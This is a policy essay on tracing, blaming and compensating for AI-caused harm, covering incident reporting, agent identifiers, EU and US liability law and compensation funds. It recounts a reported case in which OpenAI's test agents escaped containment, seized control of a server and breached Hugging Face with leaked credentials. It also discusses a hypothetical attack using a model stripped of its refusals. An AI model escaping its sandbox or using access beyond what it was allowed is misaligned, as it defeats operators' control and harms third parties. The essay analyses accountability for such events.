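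Police can also investigate without tracing the model, by finding out who rented the servers, how that person paid and where any ransom went. If the attacker moves the ransom through a cryptocurrency exchange that checks identities, the exchange may have a name on file. A partner who feels cheated out of a share may talk, or an unrelated arrest may expose the group, as in Taiwan.

Suppose server and payment records have a 20% chance of leading to the attacker, and an informant or a mistake has a 10% chance. If all three routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

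$$1 - (1 - 0.015)(1 - 0.20)(1 - 0.10) \approx 0.29$$

On these assumptions, investigators would have a 28% chance of finding the attacker without tracing the model, and tracing it would add about one percentage point.

The routes wouldn't be fully independent, since one seized server might hold both a payment record and the name of the model. Evidence about the model can also be more useful after an arrest than before it. If the weights and transcripts on a suspect's computer match files from the attack servers, prosecutors can connect that computer to the attack on the hospitals. Identifying the base model might help other hospitals recognise the next attack, even if the first attacker is never caught.

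If the attacker had used a hosted model, the provider might have found the account from the times of the attacks or the addresses of the targets, and could have closed it before anyone knew whose it was. With a private model, police have to find the operator, or at least the servers, before they can stop the attacks.

### What incident reports would tell the authorities

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect.

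OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after finding the connection, faster than either deadline would have required. But deadlines that start when a developer discovers an incident couldn't have made OpenAI find the connection sooner. The agents broke in on 11 July, and for the next nine days OpenAI didn't know its models were involved.

It isn't clear that the breach would have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. A loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to produce hacking, not an escape onto the internet, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applies.

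The larger gap is that the laws may not require anyone involved to report the attack. In the invented attack, the person who ran the model isn't a frontier developer and would be unlikely to report the crime anyway. The student who published the model wouldn't have a duty to report either, because removing refusals takes almost no compute, far less than the laws' threshold. The base model's developer might learn of the attack only from the news, and may be outside the United States or below the compute threshold.

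The hospitals would probably have to report the incident under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. When nobody knows which model caused an incident, reports from victims are more useful than reports from developers. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. A victim like Hugging Face could have sent its logs through that system, and officials could have asked the large developers to search for matching credentials and server names.

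Such a search could have identified OpenAI several days earlier, if Hugging Face had shared the right details and OpenAI had checked them promptly. It would not have identified a private operator, because no developer would have matching logs. It might still have helped, because if every large provider had quickly reported no match, that would suggest that police should look for an open-weight model or a provider that doesn't cooperate.

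### Identifiers for AI agents

Another proposal would have AI agents identify themselves when they use a website or other service. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggested identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents' activities easier to follow. Their later work considers identifiers for individual instances of a system, and ways to link an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it.

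An AI agent's identifier could work like a number plate. The company running the agent would assign it a number and record which customer was using it. When the agent contacted a hospital's booking system, the agent would present its number, and the hospital would save the number with the request. If the agent caused damage, the hospital could give the number to the company, which would look up the customer. The public wouldn't need to see the customer's name.

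An AI agent's identifier has to refer to a particular agent or customer, because thousands of people may use the same model at once. It also has to be hard to forge. The company that issues it could sign it cryptographically, so that a hospital or bank could check where it came from. The hospital or bank could then refuse agents that had no valid identifier, or give them fewer permissions.

Agent identifiers would help most when an operator wants to behave responsibly but loses control of an agent. If OpenAI's agents had carried reliable identifiers, Hugging Face might have known on the first day whom to call. The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server accidentally served as an identifier, but Hugging Face apparently didn't recognise it.

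But OpenAI's agents also showed how an identifier could fail. They got onto the internet by a route OpenAI hadn't intended, so a system that attached identifiers at the normal exit might have missed them. They found Hugging Face users' credentials online and used them to get in. They also sent some traffic through other people's accounts and services. An identifier lost or stolen along the way could lead investigators to an innocent customer.

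An attacker with a private model could leave the identifier out. Websites could reject unidentified agents, but an agent can imitate a person using a browser, and an intruder who gets in through a software flaw bypasses the identity check. Identifiers therefore depend on cooperation from the operator, the companies that pass on its traffic and the service receiving the request, and the attacker in the hospital case would not have cooperated.

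### Causing an incident and being to blame for it

Finding whose model caused an incident doesn't settle who was at fault. OpenAI's models caused the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI's staff hadn't asked them to attack the company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent".

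A court would also want to know what OpenAI knew before the breach, because a company can be careless without being malicious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

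On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. The company took the system offline, removed shared credentials from new tests and blocked the vulnerable routes. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet.

These facts support an argument that OpenAI was careless, since it restarted dangerous tests two days after learning that agents had taken over a system meant to contain them. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents then used another that nobody had known about. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also reports that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood the importance of the message board.

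Other parties also contributed to the breach. The maker of Artifactory had left flaws in its software, Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own, and several users' credentials were exposed online. The breach might not have happened if one of these had been absent, but that doesn't make them all equally to blame. A user who accidentally published a password could hardly have expected a group of experimental AI agents to find it.

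Blame is easier to assign when an operator sends an AI to attack someone. The operator in the telecoms case left most of the work to the agent and sometimes wrote little more than "Go on". The agent chose many of the technical steps, but the operator chose the target and told it to proceed, and not knowing exactly how the agent would break in does little to excuse that.

In the hospital attack, the person who launched the ransomware would bear most of the blame. The student who removed the model's refusals helped make the attack possible, but might have intended the model for security research. The developer's release of the original model was also a cause, because the attacker couldn't have used this model without it. Whether the developer was at fault would depend on what it had found when testing the model without refusals, and on how much harder the attack would have been with another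 model already available.

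## Who pays when the responsible party cannot be found?

In the EU, a patient hurt in the hypothetical hospital attack might get compensation even if nobody finds the attacker. Under rules that start to apply on 9 December 2026, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if a criminal exploited the defect. If the ransomware stopped an infusion pump, for example, the patient could sue the pump's maker for leaving it poorly protected. The hospital couldn't use these rules to recover the cost of its locked computers, and the rules would rarely make the publisher of the attacker's model liable. In the United States, victims would generally have to show that someone they can find was careless or sold a defective product.

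### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. The Directive originally covered products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026", which left products launched on that day under neither law. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the date to 8 December. Products already on the EU market by then stay under the 1985 law, and it is uncertain whether that law treats software as a product. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so the Directive could cover a derivative that a company launches in 2027 even if the base model came out in 2026.

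Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Only individuals can get compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. The Directive excludes property that people use exclusively for work and any data they use for work, so a firm whose code Composer 2 deleted would have no claim. An invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself, so the victim of a sexual deepfake would have to prove psychological harm. The victim would also need a commercial supplier to sue.

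Software is now explicitly a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, pre-publication text), whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The recitals, or explanatory notes, list AI systems as software and treat their developers as manufacturers, but they do not count information, including "mere source code", as a product. A developer who published only weights could argue that the file is information until somebody adds software to run it. That argument seems weak, since nobody reads a weights file for its content, but a court will have to settle it.

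### When the modifier counts as the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Unlike the EU's one-third rule for AI providers, this rule has no compute threshold. If product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, a change counts as one if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Removing a model's refusals could meet both conditions, even if it takes only a minute.

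OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before releasing it, so it clearly foresaw that others might do the same. Under the condition about foresight, a modifier who removed the model's refusals could therefore argue that the change was not "substantial". The recitals provide a counterargument, because they treat a change to a product's risk profile as substantial and don't mention foresight.

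Under the Directive, a manufacturer's control includes authorising or consenting to a modification, and open licences such as Apache 2.0 expressly let anyone modify the work. On a literal reading, a company that releases weights commercially under such a licence has consented to every derivative in advance and remains liable for defects that others add. A court might reject this reading because a developer that gives everyone permission has no say over any particular change. Similarly, under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to add-ons merely by failing to prohibit them, although an open licence does grant permission.

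### Evidence and missing manufacturers

Once a victim has made a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

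When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help a victim only against a company they have already identified, because the Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. A victim who wanted Hugging Face to reveal an uploader's account details would need another legal basis.

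The Directive helps when a product comes through a shop or other distributor. If the victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. Anyone who resells AI products therefore has good reason to record where they came from.

An online marketplace has the same duty only if it leads an average consumer to believe that it supplies the product itself or controls the seller. A Hugging Face page that shows a stranger's user name next to a free download probably doesn't give that impression.

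Victims have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The three years therefore don't start while a victim has no reasonable way to identify the manufacturer. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, unless the victim has already sued.

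### Three derivatives under the Directive

Suppose a German company fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model and sells it as an app that advises people on their medicines. The app recommends a dangerous dose that puts a customer in hospital. The company is liable as the manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. A disclaimer wouldn't protect it, since the Directive overrides contract terms that limit liability to injured people.

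Blaming the base model wouldn't help the company much either, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it chose to build in. A company that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its changes didn't affect, but that is hard to prove when fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the model. The customer could also sue the Chinese developer if the base model was itself defective, though collecting damages might be difficult.

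Suppose the Polish hobbyist from the first section's chain publishes a merged model free of charge, and a Spanish company builds it into a similar app. The company, not the hobbyist, would be liable for the merged model's defects. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and under its recitals the original maker stays protected even when a company later puts the software in a product. The company can't use the Directive to recover the cost from the hobbyist, so it has a reason to test what it downloads.

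Some open-weight models may not qualify as open-source software, which the recitals describe as having openly shared source code. The hobbyist would probably escape liability anyway, since the Directive covers only commercial supply. A company such as Alibaba is more exposed to liability, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. Giving away weights to attract customers to a company's cloud service might well count as commercial supply.

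The hardest case is a model that someone has stripped of its safeguards and published anonymously. In the hospital attack, the student who published the model charged nothing, so the Directive probably wouldn't cover the upload. The attacker didn't supply a product to anyone. The patients could sue the attacker under national law, but only if police found out who it was.

If the developer had supplied the base model commercially, the patients could argue that it was defective because a stranger can remove its safeguards in minutes, but they would probably lose. The weakness is well known, so the developer couldn't reply that it was impossible to discover. But the developer could argue that the model was safe enough at release, that the student created the defect and that the attacker could have used another model.

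They would have a better claim against the maker of the hacked pump if the pump had reached the market after the new rules began. Under those rules, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the recitals give the example of a hacker exploiting a security flaw.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned another law to help victims who sue over someone's fault rather than a defective product. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* dates the proposal to 28 September 2022. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the harm unless the defendant rebutted it. National fault rules can cover losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, so the law could have helped more kinds of victim.

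In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator on the file, called this a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025), but Parliament's internal market committee thought the proposal premature and unnecessary. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed US Vice-President JD Vance's criticism of EU regulation, though the proposal was already in trouble.

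A study that Parliament published in July 2025 found that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended strict liability for it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October. In December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against taking the Commission to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

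The dispute revived after AI agents broke into outside companies in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said several members of Parliament had concluded that the law didn't fully protect people or European businesses from AI companies' experiments. Hugging Face, for instance, wouldn't have received compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company and OpenAI was still testing its agents.

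Parliament debated the matter on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "big reluctance" among national governments and said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already address some of the issues (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that its fines punish companies but don't compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

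Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. Van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, which has to pay for the damage. Centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. She also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI to shape global rules, and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

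The critics are right that the existing laws leave gaps, and Síkela's explanation is more about politics than merits. But the withdrawn directive would have done little about an anonymous model, because a presumption of causality helps only a victim who has someone to sue.

### Altered products in American law

In the United States, victims can sue for negligence if someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injury. They must show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the carelessness and was closely enough connected to it. A later act by someone else, especially a deliberate crime, can break that connection, but it usually doesn't if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can't easily shift all the blame to a burglar.

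A developer that publishes weights knows that people will remove a model's refusals, so a court might find the attack on the hospitals foreseeable. The patients would still have to prove that publishing the model was careless. The developer could argue that the attacker would have done the same damage with another open-weight model.

Two New York cases show how courts treat altered products. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for a customer's substantial alteration, even if it was foreseeable. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger.

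By analogy, *Robinson* would protect a base model's developer when someone else removed the model's refusals. *Liriano* wouldn't help the hospital patients much, because a warning wouldn't have stopped the attacker. Other states treat foreseeable alterations differently, and American courts have not settled whether model weights are a product. Critics of the SAFE AI Act draft fear it would make developers liable for derivatives that others have altered in this way.

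### Could developers pay by market share?

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a Supreme Court of California case, the victims knew which drug had injured them but not which company had made it. Their mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and the daughters developed cancer or precancerous growths years later. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so long nobody could tell which company's pills a particular mother had taken.

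The court started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man and one shot hit his eye. Each hunter had to pay unless he could prove that he hadn't fired that shot, because otherwise the victim would have got nothing. That reasoning didn't fit *Sindell*, where the company that made the pills might not have been among the defendants. So the court let victims sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES their mothers might have taken. Each maker would pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it proved that its pills couldn't have caused the injury.

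Suppose DES injured 1,000 women, each with losses of $1 million, and one company sold 20% of the pills. The company would pay each woman $200,000, or $200 million altogether. It would pay the same total if it fully compensated only the 200 women its own pills injured. The company therefore pays about the right amount overall, even though the court is probably wrong about who injured any one woman.

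This works because every DES pill was equally dangerous. AI models aren't. If $s_i$ is a model's share of downloads and $r_i$ is the chance that a download leads to harm, its developer's proper share of the cost is

$$\frac{s_i r_i}{\sum_j s_j r_j}$$

For DES, $r$ is the same for every maker, so it cancels out and leaves only market share. Nobody knows the real values of $r$ for AI models, but suppose an ordinary model has 99% of downloads, a stripped version has 1%, and a download of the stripped version is 300 times as likely to lead to an attack. The ordinary model would then account for 99/(99 + 300), or about 25%, of the harm, but its developer would pay 99% of the cost if costs were split by market share.

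The makers of many stripped models are anonymous, so victims might be unable to bring a substantial share of them to court. *Sindell* relaxed only the requirement to prove which company caused the injury. The victims still had to show that the companies had done something wrong, and a developer that tested its model carefully before publishing it may have done nothing wrong.

Dividing damages by market share could work for copies of the same model. Suppose three companies repackage a model with the same conversion error, and an app built on one of the copies gives a patient the wrong dose. If the app's maker no longer knows which copy it used, the copies are as interchangeable as DES pills. But in the hospital attack, police know who published the model, but not which of 10,000 people used it in the attack. Most of those people did nothing wrong, so neither *Summers* nor *Sindell* would justify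 making them all pay.

Justice Richardson, who dissented in *Sindell*, objected that a company could have to pay even when it had probably played no part in the injury. Many courts apparently share his doubts. Miller & Zois' *Market Share Liability in Maryland*, a law firm's guide, reports that Maryland rejects the doctrine and that most states haven't adopted it.

### Compensation funds and compulsory insurance

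A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody finds the responsible party. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries use or create such schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", when nobody is liable under its rules or the liable company is insolvent. Countries don't have to do so, and the provision covers only damage from defective products. If an attacker used a model with its safeguards removed and the model worked as intended, the victim might therefore need a broader scheme under national law.

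Road accidents offer a closer precedent. In Britain, drivers must have insurance, and insurers finance a body that compensates people injured by untraced drivers. An AI fund could work similarly, but deciding who should contribute is much harder.

| Who contributes | Reason to charge them | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Large original developers | They are few and rich, and decide which weights to publish | Foreign developers may refuse, leaving their competitors to pay for harm from their models |
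| Companies that sell derivatives or run models for customers | They profit from the models and are easier to find | They pay for harm by people who run models privately |
| Buyers of data-centre chips | The levy reaches private operators of the largest models | Weather forecasters pay, while people who run small models at home don't |
| Taxpayers | The fund doesn't depend on finding any AI company | No developer saves money by being careful |

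A fund can weaken developers' incentive to take care. Suppose ten developers contribute equally, and one of them could spend €5 million on tests that would prevent €20 million of harm. If it had to pay for that harm itself, it would save €15 million by testing. Under the fund, its contributions would fall by only €2 million, so testing would leave it €3 million worse off.

The fund could restore some of the incentive by charging more for riskier models, such as those that can carry out serious attacks once someone has removed their refusals. It could also pay victims quickly and then sue anyone at fault. The Directive already lets someone who has taken over a victim's rights bring such a claim. A fund wouldn't make an attacker who expects never to be caught any less careful, but a hospital might spend less on security if the fund also covered the hospital's losses. Paying only injured people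 would avoid much of that problem.

Compulsory insurance makes sense for companies that sell AI products. Insurers can charge careless companies more, and they might refuse to cover a derivative whose maker can't say what it was built from. That could improve record-keeping more than an optional field on Hugging Face does. But liability insurance pays only when the insured person is liable, so it can't compensate the victims of an unknown attacker who never bought any.

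Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they have few past claims to go on and a single flaw in a base model could bring claims against thousands of products at once. The Directive doesn't require companies to buy insurance, and it bars countries from capping what companies owe victims. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.
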